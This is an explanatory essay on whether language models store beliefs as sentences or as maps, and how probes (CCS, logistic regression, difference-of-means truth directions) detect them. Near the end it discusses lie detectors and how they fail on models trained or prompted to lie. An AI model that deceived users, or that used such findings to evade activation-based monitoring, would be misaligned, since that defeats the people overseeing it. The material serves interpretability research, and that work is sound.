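# What probes assume about the format of beliefs in language models

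## Sentences, maps and probes

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given the words "Oslo is the capital of", it computes a probability for each possible next word, and the program running it picks one. The model computes millions of intermediate numbers in the process, and some AI researchers try to find out from these numbers what the model takes to be true. They usually use a probe, a small model they train to predict some property of a text, such as whether a statement is true, from the large model's intermediate numbers alone.

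Deciding what a probe should look for involves an assumption about how the model stores information. A researcher who looks for a true-or-false mark on each statement assumes the model stores something like a list of sentences, while one who looks for the latitude of each city assumes something closer to a map. Philosophers treat this as a question of format, meaning how a representation is built and carries its content, as distinct from what that content is. In *Mapping the Minds of Others*, a study of how apes might understand other minds, Boyle (2019) points out that the sentence "my house is white" and a picture of the house can express the same thing in different formats.

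"Belief" here means an internal state that tracks how things are and guides the model's output. The term implies nothing about whether the model is conscious.

### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a running list of numbers, often several thousand long, which researchers call the residual stream. Each layer takes this list as input, together with information from earlier tokens, and adds its result to it. An activation is the list for one token at one layer. Researchers often think of activations geometrically. Williams (2025) explains in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that a list of n numbers fixes a point in a space of n dimensions, so two activations can be near each other or far apart,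 and one region can lie inside another.

The simplest probe works on a weighted sum:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The expression w·h means "multiply each number in h by its weight and add up the results". The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1, so p can serve as a probability. To train the probe, a researcher runs labelled true and false statements through the language model, records the activations, and adjusts w and b until p is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. The language model does not change. This is a linear probe. Its output depends only on how far the activation lies along the direction w, and the boundary between activations classified as true and those classified as false is flat. To predict a quantity such as latitude, the researcher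 drops the sigmoid and uses w·h + b as the estimate.

A nonlinear probe can also use products or other combinations of the numbers in h. It is usually a small neural network that computes several weighted sums, applies a nonlinear function to each one (such as setting negative values to zero), and combines the results. Its boundary can curve, so it can find patterns that a linear probe misses, but it can also do more of the computation itself.

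Researchers probe a model's activations rather than simply asking it questions because its text depends on many things besides the facts. A model writing a story about a moon made of cheese will write that the moon is made of cheese. A model that learned from human writing may repeat a common mistake even if its internal states distinguish the mistake from the truth, and a model that deceived its users would do so in its text. Activations come before the text in the causal chain, so if the model has a state that tracks how things are, that state should leave some trace in the activations before the model produces any words.

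However, a successful probe shows only that half of the definition of belief is met: a researcher can recover some information from the activation. To test the other half, whether the model uses that information, researchers intervene by changing the activation and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

### Beliefs as sentences

Around 1323, William of Ockham worked out in detail the idea that thought takes place in a mental language. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the idea its modern form in *The Language of Thought* (1975). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describes the mind as containing symbols that behave like words. A symbol for whales and a symbol for mammals combine into a mental sentence which means that whales are mammals, and to believe that whales are mammals is to have this sentence in one's "belief box". The box stands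 for a role, and a sentence is in it if the thinker relies on that sentence when drawing conclusions and choosing what to do.

Many philosophers accept that a proposition (what a sentence and a good translation of it both express) can have parts, so that "P and Q" contains both P and Q. Fodor added that the mental state of believing "P and Q" has parts too, and that one of them is of the same type that occurs when the thinker believes P alone. This matters for probing because, if a language model worked this way, whatever pattern stands for Oslo in "Oslo is north of Rome" would also appear in "Rome is north of Oslo", in a different role.

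Recent defenders of the hypothesis have made it easier to test. The entry on it in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists six properties that tend to occur together in a language of thought, though a given system may lack some of them. Its representations have discrete parts. A part keeps its identity when its role changes, as Abdel does between "Abdel drove Louise" and "Louise drove Abdel". Predicates combine with arguments to form something true or false. Operators such as "not" and "if…then" build larger sentences from smaller ones. Inferences run automatically on the structure of the sentences. The symbols can stand for abstract things, such as justice.

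A language model could have sentence-like representations even though it is made of weighted sums. Chalmers, in *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*, separates the claim that thought has sentence-like representations from the stronger claim that the mind computes directly on symbols with no inner structure. Neural networks count against the stronger claim, since they compute on individual units that often mean nothing by themselves, but they are compatible with the first. Chalmers thinks it arguable that current language models represent structured facts such as "Biden is president" while computing in this lower-level way.

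Daniel Dennett raised an older worry in a review of Fodor's book. A programmer had said of a rival's chess program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful for beating the program, yet nothing in the program meant "I should get my queen out early". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor replied by limiting the hypothesis, requiring explicit representations for beliefs that act as causes in a mental process but not for merely tacit ones. If a probe fails to find a belief, the model may still behave as if it held that belief without storing it anywhere as a separate item, as the chess program did.

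### Beliefs as maps

The rival picture goes back to Frank Ramsey, who described belief as a "map of the neighbouring space by which we steer". Ramsey probably did not mean this very literally, but later philosophers took it as a proposal about the format of beliefs. Blumson's *Mental Maps* (2012) traces the idea from Ramsey through David Armstrong and David Lewis to David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson.

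In *Reduction of Mind* (1994), Lewis imagines a sheet of paper that carries the information that Collingwood is east of Fitzroy (both are suburbs of Melbourne), and asks whether one could tear off a scrap that carries that information and nothing else. If the sheet is covered with writing, perhaps one could, since that very sentence may be on it. If the sheet is a map, any scrap that shows Collingwood east of Fitzroy will also show something of their sizes and shapes, and that they adjoin. Lewis concludes that if the mind works like a map, it has no smallest pieces that one could count as single beliefs, and "beliefs" is a "bogus plural", like "the blues". One may still explain an action by the belief that Collingwood is east of Fitzroy, but the cause is then the whole map, which also represents many other things. Lewis adds in passing that a hologram, or a connectionist network (the ancestor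 of today's neural networks), is even less like a page of writing, because tearing a hologram blurs the detail but keeps the overall arrangement.

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson made a similar point with a jigsaw. One can cut a map into pieces in many ways, but no way of cutting it gives basic units, because maps have "no natural minimum unit of truth-assessable representation".

Blumson objects that this does not separate maps from languages as cleanly as it seems to. The lower half of a world map represents the southern hemisphere, so parts of maps represent parts of what the whole represents. The parts are also reusable, since a map of Sydney can occur inside a map of New South Wales or a map of the world. If having reusable, meaningful parts made a format sentence-like, maps would be sentence-like too.

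A better way to distinguish maps from sentences is to look at what happens when the information changes. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp considered whether thought could occur in maps in *Thinking with maps* (2007). In *Why Maps are Not Propositional* (2018), she observes that moving one marker on a map updates its spatial relations to every other marker at once. That update cannot be left incomplete. Someone who rewrites one sentence in a set still has to find and correct the others, and it is easy to miss some and leave well-formed sentences that contradict each other. This criterion suits research on neural networks better than torn paper does, because a researcher can change an activation and count what else changes.

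The same structure makes some contents hard to express. In ordinary language one can state that someone in a red shirt is carrying a gun without saying where they are, but on a map, as Camp notes, one has to put that person somewhere. "Everyone in a red shirt is carrying a gun" is even harder to express. The best a map-maker can do is mark all the known cases and hope that readers take the absence of other markers to mean that there are no others. Boyle describes an agent, Robin, who goes to where she thinks some food is and finds nothing. Robin may well still believe that the food exists, but a simple map of her beliefs has nowhere to put it, and without a marker the map doesn't represent the food at all.

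Negation is hard to show on a map for a related reason. A missing marker can mean "there is no petrol station here", but it can also mean that the map-maker did not know or did not care whether there was one. In Camp's example, a hand-drawn route to a party may show one petrol station without implying that the road has no others. Simple maps tend to blur the distinction, which sentences preserve, between denying something and not mentioning it. Disjunction needs an added convention, such as stripes for "either here or there". Boyle argues that the more a map borrows from other notations in this way, the harder it becomes to read and update.

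Margolis and Laurence (2002), in *Lewis's Strawman*, raise these limits as objections to Lewis. They ask what property of a map could correspond to the belief that Sam believes that Cathy said that Dave hoped she would win, or to the belief that sugar would dissolve if one put it in this coffee. They also point out that people seem able to think just that San Francisco is north of Los Angeles, without thinking anything about the size of either city. Schwartz and Fresco (2025), in *Mapping content*, go further and argue that the cognitive maps mammals use to navigate are probably not belief-like states, because their structure seems to differ from that of beliefs. These are good reasons to doubt that all human thought is map-like, but a mind could still use both formats. That is a common position in cognitive science, and Fodor himself came close to it when he allowed mental images to work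 alongside mental sentences.

A map need not be laid out in physical space. Camp allows for maps in a computer or a brain, provided that changing the relations among a map's elements automatically changes what it represents in the matching way. A looser standard would count far too many things as maps because, as Williams warns, one can find a correspondence between almost any two structures given enough freedom in matching their items. A pattern in the activations might match the layout of Europe by coincidence, or because it mirrors something else, such as how often city names occur together in text, which in turn mirrors geography. On the accounts Williams reviews, the pattern counts as a representation when the system exploits the correspondence and succeeds at its task because of it.

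### Ten cities

A system could store the positions of ten cities on a flat surface as two coordinates per city, x for how far east it is and y for how far north, which makes 20 numbers. No single number corresponds to "Oslo is north of Rome", but comparing the two cities' y-values shows whether the claim is true. The same comparison works for all 90 claims of the form "A is north of B", since there are ten choices for A and nine for B.

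The other method is to store the 90 sentences, each marked true or false. This works as well if all the marks are right. But the marks are independent, so "Oslo is north of Paris", "Paris is north of Rome" and "Rome is north of Oslo" can all be marked true. Coordinates cannot represent this cycle, because Oslo's y-value would have to be greater than itself. There are 2^90 ways to mark 90 sentences, or about 10^27. Ignoring ties, only 3,628,800 of them fit any arrangement of ten cities, one for each way of ranking the cities from north to south.

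Rome appears in 18 of the 90 claims, nine times in first place and nine times in second. If Rome starts as the southernmost city and moves to the far north, all 18 claims change their truth value. (A smaller move changes fewer claims, or none.) On the map, this takes a change to one number, Rome's y. The list needs a further process to find and rewrite the 18 marks, and it becomes inconsistent if that process stops after five.

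Linear probes are not limited to sentences, because a linear probe can also read some claims perfectly from a map. In the example, suppose the activation h consists of the 20 coordinates. A linear probe with a weight of 1 on Oslo's y, −1 on Rome's y and 0 on everything else gives a score above one half exactly when Oslo is north of Rome. If h is the list instead, a linear probe can read the same claim perfectly by putting all its weight on the mark for that sentence.

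Take a different claim about the same map, "A is nearer to C than B is". It is true when

(x_A − x_C)² + (y_A − y_C)² < (x_B − x_C)² + (y_B − y_C)²

This condition contains squares and products of coordinates. No weighted sum of the 20 numbers gives the right answer for every arrangement, so the probe has to be nonlinear. The format is the same for both claims, and only the question differs. If the system also stored the squares and products, a linear probe would work for both claims.

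A list of separate sentences can also require a nonlinear probe. Suppose the list records each verdict with two numbers, each either 1 or −1, and a sentence counts as true when the two are equal. The true cases are then (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the false ones are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and no straight line separates them. Whether a belief can be read linearly therefore does not establish whether it is stored as a sentence or as part of a map. Researchers still dispute whether language models encode most of their features linearly, but resolving that dispute would not settle the format.

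### What each format predicts for a probe

Fodor and Camp were not writing about probes, so the predictions here are inferences from the formats they described.

Sentence-like and map-like formats handle negation differently. In a sentence-like format, "not" is a reusable part that attaches to other sentences. A probe that has found the mark for truth should give opposite verdicts on a statement and its denial, even on topics absent from its training data. The format does not guarantee this, since a list can hold both a sentence and its denial as true. In a map, the difference between the two cities' y-values determines the verdict on both "Oslo is north of Rome" and "Oslo is not north of Rome", so verdicts read directly from the map cannot conflict. But a map should do badly on bare denials, because someone who learns only that a town is not in Spain can store that as a sentence but would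 not know where to put the town on a map.

One way to check coherence across claims is to collect a probe's verdicts on all 90 claims and look for cycles. A cycle is evidence against a single map, unless the probe's own errors produced it. The absence of cycles is only weak evidence for a single map, because a list copied from a good atlas has none either. If a researcher trains one probe to estimate each city's latitude and then compares the estimates, this choice of readout guarantees coherence whatever the model has stored, because comparisons between numbers on a line cannot form a cycle.

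Interventions give a sharper test. If a researcher moves one city in a map, up to 18 claims should change together, and the 72 that do not mention the city should stay the same. Flipping one mark in a list should change one claim, and the rest should follow only if the model infers them. A partial update is therefore hard to reconcile with a single map that the model uses for all its answers. A full update fits a map well, but it also fits a list combined with good inference, which a language model could carry out in its many later layers.

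The number of separate things a probe has to find may be more informative about the format of beliefs than whether the probe is linear. If a model stores ten cities as a map, a probe should be able to find 20 quantities, two coordinates for each city, and a researcher should be able to use them to calculate relations the probe wasn't trained on, such as distances. A sentence-like store should instead contain recurring parts, such as a pattern for Oslo that stays the same across sentences and roles, and a marker for truth that doesn't depend on the topic.

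Researchers mostly give the model one statement at a time and record the activation at the statement's last token. By then the model may already have used whatever it has stored to judge the statement true or false. We would therefore expect to find a true-or-false signal at the end of "Oslo is north of Rome" whether the model had looked the sentence up in a list or compared two positions on a map.

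## The first truth classifiers and their failure on negated sentences

Two groups reported a true-or-false signal of this kind. In December 2022, one group found it without using labels, relying on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. In April 2023, another group trained its probe on sentences that people had labelled true or false.

### A probe trained with labels

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, started from the argument that training might well produce an internal state that tracks whether a sentence is true, because such a state would help a model predict what follows. For example, a text claiming that the sun orbits the Earth will likely go on to call this an old misconception, while a text claiming that the Earth orbits the sun is more likely to go on to discuss the other planets. The same model can still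 write falsehoods, because it produces one token at a time and cannot revise earlier ones. Once it has written "Pluto is the smallest", few true endings are left. GPT-4 completed the sentence with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false, since Pluto is the second largest.

The two researchers wrote 6,084 sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they turned a row of a table into a true sentence ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and made a false one by substituting a value from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). For the scientific facts, they had ChatGPT write well-known facts and the opposite of each. Two people checked the results, and the researchers dropped the 48 sentences that either checker questioned.

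They ran these sentences through OPT-6.7b and LLaMA2-7b, two models with about seven billion parameters and 32 layers each, and recorded the activation at the final word in layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32. They trained separate probes for each layer. Each probe was a small nonlinear neural network with three hidden layers. It was trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so it could not succeed just by learning which cities go with which countries.

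Guessing would give about 50% accuracy. On OPT, accuracy was highest at the 20th layer, where it averaged 71% and ranged from 61% on animals to 81% on cities. On LLaMA2, it was highest at the 16th layer, where it averaged 83% and ranged from 69% on elements to 92% on cities. When the researchers showed OPT a few labelled examples and asked it directly whether sentences were true, it was right only 54% of the time. The same kind of probe was no more accurate than this on sentence representations from BERT, an older language model, so the wording of the sentences probably didn't reveal the answers.

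The probe did less well on 245 sentences generated by OPT. Its accuracy was 64% at the best layer, partly because it classified about 70% of the sentences as true when just under half were. Raising the threshold for classifying a sentence as true increased accuracy to 71%.

### A probe trained without labels

Labels are only available where people know the answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) developed contrast-consistent search (CCS) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, hoping it might still work when nobody knows the answers.

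It starts with a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". The two texts form a contrast pair. They differ in their last word, and they also differ in that one is true and the other false. To remove the difference in wording, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". A linear probe then assigns a probability of being true to each half of the pair, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training adjusts the probe's weights to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

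loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for everything, so the second term adds 0.25 in that case. Outputting 0 for everything would make the second term zero, but the first term would then be 1.

Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No". The loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives 0.2 to "Yes" and 0.9 to "No" instead, the loss is (0.2 − 0.1)² + 0.2², which is also 0.05. To answer the question, the method averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.85 for "Yes" in the first case and 0.15 in the second. Since these opposite answers have the same loss, the method can sort questions into two groups, but the loss doesn't determine which group is the true one. Burns and colleagues scored every test set both ways round and kept the higher figure, so their accuracies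 can't fall below 50%. They also described how to identify the true group, in principle, without labels, by using statements joined by "and".

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested its probe on ten datasets, including film review sentiment, topic classification, story endings and common-sense questions, and on six models: T5, UnifiedQA, T0, GPT-J, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. The probe usually used the last token's activation in the last layer. The averages exclude T0 because it had already been trained on nine of the ten datasets. Across the other five models, the probe's accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a linear probe trained with labels. The unsupervised probe reached 82.1% on UnifiedQA but only 61.7% on GPT-J, the only one of the six with the decoder-only architecture of today's chatbots.

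A probe trained on one dataset often worked about as well on the others. For example, a probe trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy when transferred. This counts against Azaria and Mitchell's complaint that CCS needs training data on the same topic as the test. Their other complaint, that it needs two versions of every statement, is fair.

Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is decent evidence that the probe did not simply copy the model's output. But the misleading prompts had little effect on most of the models, so the result comes from one model. Correctly answered questions also had a similar effect, so UnifiedQA may have done worse because the prompt was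 unusual rather than because it was imitating errors.

### One mark per sentence

Both methods come close to assuming a belief box with a label on each sentence, though neither paper names a format for beliefs. Each probe takes the activation from one token at one layer and returns one number for how likely the whole sentence is to be true. Azaria and Mitchell tested on unseen topics, which makes sense only if the label for truth looks much the same for a sentence about llamas as for one about hydrogen. Burns and colleagues also assumed that a single direction carries the label and that answering "No" instead of "Yes" reverses it.

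They also acknowledged that their method can work only if the model actively evaluates whether its input is true, and that they did not know when models do that. If a model stored a map of Europe and compared two cities' positions only when a question required it, its activations at the last token of "Oslo is north of Rome" might not represent whether the sentence is true. The loss doesn't allow for this, since it rewards the probe for giving a confident answer on every pair.

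### Adding "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested both methods on negated sentences. If a probe has found what a model takes to be true, it should also work on sentences that contain "not".

Levinstein and Herrmann used code and data shared by Azaria and Mitchell to rebuild the labelled probe on a larger model, LLaMA 30b, which has 60 layers. They read activations at layers 52, 56 and 60, added 10,000 sentences about capitals to the training data, and kept the best of ten probes for each test. The method worked as well as before on ordinary sentences. They then negated some of the scientific facts and sentences about companies, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated sentences were true.

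| Topic of the test sentences | Ordinary sentences | Negated sentences, none in training | Negated sentences, after training on negations from the other topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

The ranges are across the three layers. On the negated facts the probes did worse than a coin toss, so they had not merely lost the signal. A probe that ignored "not" completely would give each negated sentence the verdict it gives the original, and would score about 18% on the facts. A probe that called every negated sentence false would score about 50%. The actual figures lie between the two, which suggests that "not" changed the probes' verdicts, but far less reliably than it should have. (Later research offers a geometric explanation.)

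For the last column of the table, Levinstein and Herrmann retrained the probes with some negated sentences included. For the probes tested on negated facts, the training data now included the original facts and 550 negated sentences about companies. These probes were still only 53–60% accurate. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the original probes had probably learned some other feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences but not elsewhere.

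That seems right for those probes, though the retraining result is weaker evidence than it looks. Learning that "The earth orbits the sun" is true may not help a probe classify "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and it could hurt if the probe gives little weight to "doesn't". The negated training sentences also came from a single topic. Levinstein and Herrmann themselves expected more varied training data to produce better probes.

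Azaria and Mitchell's published paper does not cite the test, but it lists their probe's scores for a few extra sentences, including two with a negation. The probe gave "Humans don't need water" a score of 0.03 and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress" 0.08. These low scores are correct because both sentences are false, but a probe that gave every negated sentence a low score would also have been correct.

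A commenter on *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a shorter version that Levinstein and Herrmann posted online, objected that they had probed layers too late in the network, since the last layers seem to be more involved in choosing the next token than in representing concepts. Azaria and Mitchell's results give this some support, since their LLaMA2 probe's accuracy fell from 83% at the middle layer to 71% at the last. But the late layers of LLaMA 30b carried enough information for a probe to exceed 80% accuracy on ordinary facts, so the choice of layer can't be the whole explanation.

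Adding "not" to a sentence did not reliably reverse these probes' classifications, so the probes had not found the general marker of truth that a sentence-like format should contain. LLaMA may still compute such a marker somewhere else. The failure isn't evidence for a map-like format either, because classifications based on a map would also have reversed.

Levinstein and Herrmann also ran CCS on LLaMA 30b, using facts and their negations as the contrast pairs. The loss was very low, but accuracy was between 50% and 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. The nonlinear probes had mostly learned to detect negation. At layer 56, they gave ordinary sentences an average score of 0.99 and negated ones 0.01. Those scores give a loss of 0.0001 regardless of which sentence in the pair is true.

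Subtracting the averages was supposed to prevent this. It does stop a linear probe from using a constant offset between the two groups, because the weighted sum then has the same average in both, but a nonlinear probe can still use other differences between them. Linear probes did no better, however, with accuracies of 53–56%, so removing the offset was not enough for the method to identify truth.

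Levinstein and Herrmann changed the original experiment by using short sentences with a negation inside, whereas Burns and colleagues had mostly used longer texts with two possible answers at the end. But Levinstein and Herrmann's pairs are closer to the idea that motivated the method, and the weak result on GPT-J had already suggested that the method might struggle with models of this type.

### Other properties that pass the same tests

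Better training data would not solve a more basic problem. To label sentences reliably, researchers have to choose ones that are indisputably true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that, among such sentences, the true ones are nearly the same as those that are true and easy to check online, those that are commonly believed, and those that a particular person believes. A probe that detected any of these properties instead of truth would score well. If some labels are wrong because a common belief is wrong, a probe for common belief would even score higher than a probe for truth.

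CCS avoids the labels, but the consistency it relies on isn't unique to truth. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that, for any property P of sentences, the probability that x is true and has P, plus the probability that x is false or lacks P, equals 1. So "true and commonly believed" passes this consistency test, just as "true" does.

A probe that applied "true and commonly believed" to both halves of a contrast pair, x and "not x", would output 0 for both when x is an obscure truth, giving a loss of 1. "Most people believe this" is a better example, as long as most people have a view on the question.

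In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved a stronger result that avoids this complication: a probe can achieve zero loss by tracking any yes-no property of questions, such as whether the question has an even number of words. If h is 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest, the probe can output h on the "Yes" half of the pair and 1 − h on the "No" half. Its outputs are then (1, 0) or (0, 1), both of which give a loss of exactly zero, and its averaged answer is h.

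The theorem shows that such probes exist, but not that they can be linear or that training would find them. To test this in practice, the researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, used the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla and a set of film reviews. CCS classified the reviews well on ordinary prompts. Then the researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50%. The researchers had trained 50 probes that differed only in their random starting weights, and a substantial number of them now separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

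A probe that only detected "Shed" would have a high loss, because the word appears in both halves of a pair and the outputs would be (1, 1), for a loss of 2. The probe has to combine the word with whether the label before it is "positive" or "negative". Since the probes were linear, Chinchilla's activations apparently already contained that combination in a form that a weighted sum could extract.

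Random words are an artificial distraction, so the researchers also tried a person's opinion. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her randomly chosen opinion of the review. CCS predicted Alice's opinion and largely ignored the review. With a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, the result was similarly clear only when Alice repeated herself emphatically. The probe may only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the answer, so Farquhar and colleagues avoid claiming that it found Alice's beliefs instead of the model's.

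In another version, the prompt explained that Alice always answers questions about companies wrongly because she dislikes capitalism, but it never stated her answer to the test question. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong answer about companies while staying accurate on other topics. Simpler methods that group the activations without the consistency loss mostly kept giving the right answer, although they had failed in the same way as CCS when the prompt stated Alice's opinion.

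These simpler methods also raise a doubt about why CCS worked. One of them takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most, without using the idea that probabilities should add up to 1. In Burns and colleagues' comparison, it reached 70.1% accuracy, against 71.2% for CCS. The accuracy of CCS therefore seems to come mostly from the contrast pairs, which hold almost everything constant except the answer, and rather little from the logic of negation.

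### How many truth-like features are there?

Burns anticipated part of the problem in a companion post from December 2022. He wrote that the paper did not show that language models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense, or that the method could separate what a model believes from what a human would say. He guessed that current models might represent only what a human would say.

He argued in defence that few features would pass the consistency test. Representing whether a statement is true and whether people think it is true might help a model answer a random question, but the model would rarely need to represent whether Bill Gates thinks so. Researchers could then find all the candidates and use a further test to choose among them. For example, on questions that no human can answer, a feature for human opinion should stay near 50%, while a feature for the model's own belief should give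 a confident answer.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict text from the internet, and each of these sets of beliefs could be about as consistent as the model's own. Neither side had counted the features, so the disagreement remained unsettled. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) is one attempt to repair the method. It changes the step that subtracts the averages, because removing the most prominent difference within the pairs does not guarantee that the next most prominent one is knowledge.

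*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the worry about other people's beliefs was justified and extends beyond CCS. The researchers had three models play characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as conspiracy theorists, and tested eight probes from earlier research on 8,916 of their answers. Many probes failed to flag the falsehoods, especially when the task was to separate correct from incorrect answers given by the same character.

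Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believe. Cooney established the hidden beliefs from the models' written reasoning and checked that these beliefs carried over to new tasks. Among 31 other models that were prompted to lie, detectors worked better on the more capable ones. On the 13 trained models, every detector based on activations or on the probabilities of the model's answers did much worse. A detector that read the written reasoning remained accurate, at 82% averaged over lies and honest answers, but partly because Cooney had selected models whose beliefs showed in their reasoning.

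## The search for a single truth direction

If a language model represents the truth of statements in one consistent way, a single direction in its activation space should separate true statements from false ones, whatever their topic or wording. Researchers call this a truth direction. The failures on negated sentences had cast doubt on whether one exists. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, searched more carefully for one in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

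### Simple sentences and an average difference

Marks and Tegmark considered some of the earlier test sentences confusing, so they wrote simple ones from templates, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Other sentences stated what Spanish words mean in English. They made negated versions by adding "not", and joined pairs of sentences with "and" or "or". True sentences are usually also probable, so as a control they collected text that is neither true nor false and ends in either a likely or an unlikely word. A negated sentence can be probable but false. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country.

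To decide where to put the probe, Marks and Tegmark showed a model two labelled statements and then asked it to label "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They replaced one activation at a time with the activation from the same place in a prompt about Toronto, for which the statement is true. The answer shifted towards "TRUE" when they replaced activations at the city's name, the end of the statement, or the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. They chose the full stop at the end of the statement for the probe, since an activation there could carry information about the whole sentence without yet representing the model's answer.

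Their probe needs almost no training. It takes the average activation of the true statements, μ⁺, and of the false ones, μ⁻, and uses the difference as its direction:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Logistic regression, the usual way to train linear probes, can miss the direction a model uses even when the resulting probe classifies well. If another feature's direction is less than 90 degrees from the truth direction, logistic regression tilts the probe away from that feature, because the tilt better separates the true training sentences from the false ones. The difference between the mean activations for true and false sentences does not tilt in this way.

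In the two larger models, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on comparisons of numbers, and the probes were more than 95% accurate on the Spanish translations with every training method they tried. The two topics seem to share little apart from truth, or something close to it. Likelihood alone doesn't explain the result, because probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on sentences where truth and likelihood conflict.

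"The Geometry of Truth" also tested whether models use the truth directions that probes find. The experiment added a direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish words, subtracted it from those of true ones, and measured how far the model's answer moved between "TRUE" and "FALSE". A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones (or the reverse). In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-of-means direction from sentences about cities and their negations scored 0.85 for false statements and 0.97 for true ones. Logistic regression probes classified the Spanish sentences about equally well, but their direction scored only 0.33 and 0.52, so a direction can separate true statements from false ones and still have much less effect on the model's answers.

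The difference-of-means direction from likely and unlikely text classified truth poorly, but intervening with it still scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same model. Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain this, though they note that truth and probability correlate strongly in the Spanish sentences. A large effect on the answer is therefore not enough to show that a direction represents truth. The experiment also measured only how the model labels a statement when asked to, and a belief is supposed to do much more than that.

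### A second direction that flips

When Marks and Tegmark plotted the activations for statements about cities together with those for their negations, true and false statements separated within each set, but along directions at right angles to each other. "Larger than" and "smaller than" sentences separated in opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter model and in the same direction in the largest model. Marks and Tegmark suggested that the activations might reflect two features, truth and something like "close association", such as that between Beijing and China.

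Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this into an equation. They approximate the activation at the end of a statement as

a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for statements with the same topic and polarity (affirmative or negated). The number τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is a general truth direction. The vector t_P also separates true from false, but in opposite directions for affirmative and negated statements.

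| Statement | τ | p | τ·p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Spain | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Paris is not in Spain | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The last column is 1 for both statements that mention France. An activation's position along t_P therefore shows whether the statement would be true without the "not", or perhaps only whether Paris and France are associated.

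Suppose a researcher trains a difference-of-means probe on affirmative statements alone. Relative to μ, the true ones lie at t_G + t_P and the false ones at −(t_G + t_P), so the probe points along t_G + t_P. The training data give it no way to tell the two vectors apart, because τ and τ·p are equal in every affirmative statement. If the vectors are at right angles, the probe's score on an affirmative statement is

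(t_G + t_P)·τ(t_G + t_P) = τ(|t_G|² + |t_P|²)

where |t_G| is the length of t_G. On a negated statement p is −1, and the score becomes

(t_G + t_P)·τ(t_G − t_P) = τ(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

If t_G has length 1 and t_P has length 2, a true affirmative statement scores 5, but a true negated statement scores −3 and a false negated statement scores 3, so the probe misclassifies every negated statement. If the lengths are equal, all negated statements score zero apart from noise, and accuracy on them falls to chance. If t_G has length 2 and t_P has length 1, true negated statements score 3, and the probe classifies them correctly but with a smaller margin than affirmative statements. The first case explains how adding "not" can push a probe's accuracy below 50%, as it did for Levinstein and Herrmann, although their probes were nonlinear, so the algebra is only a guide to them.

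Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements should fix this, because t_P then cancels out of the averages in the equation and the probe points along t_G. A few negated statements aren't enough. If they make up a fraction q of the training set, the probe points along t_G + (1 − 2q)·t_P, and when t_P is twice as long as t_G, q must exceed three eighths for the probe to classify negated statements correctly.

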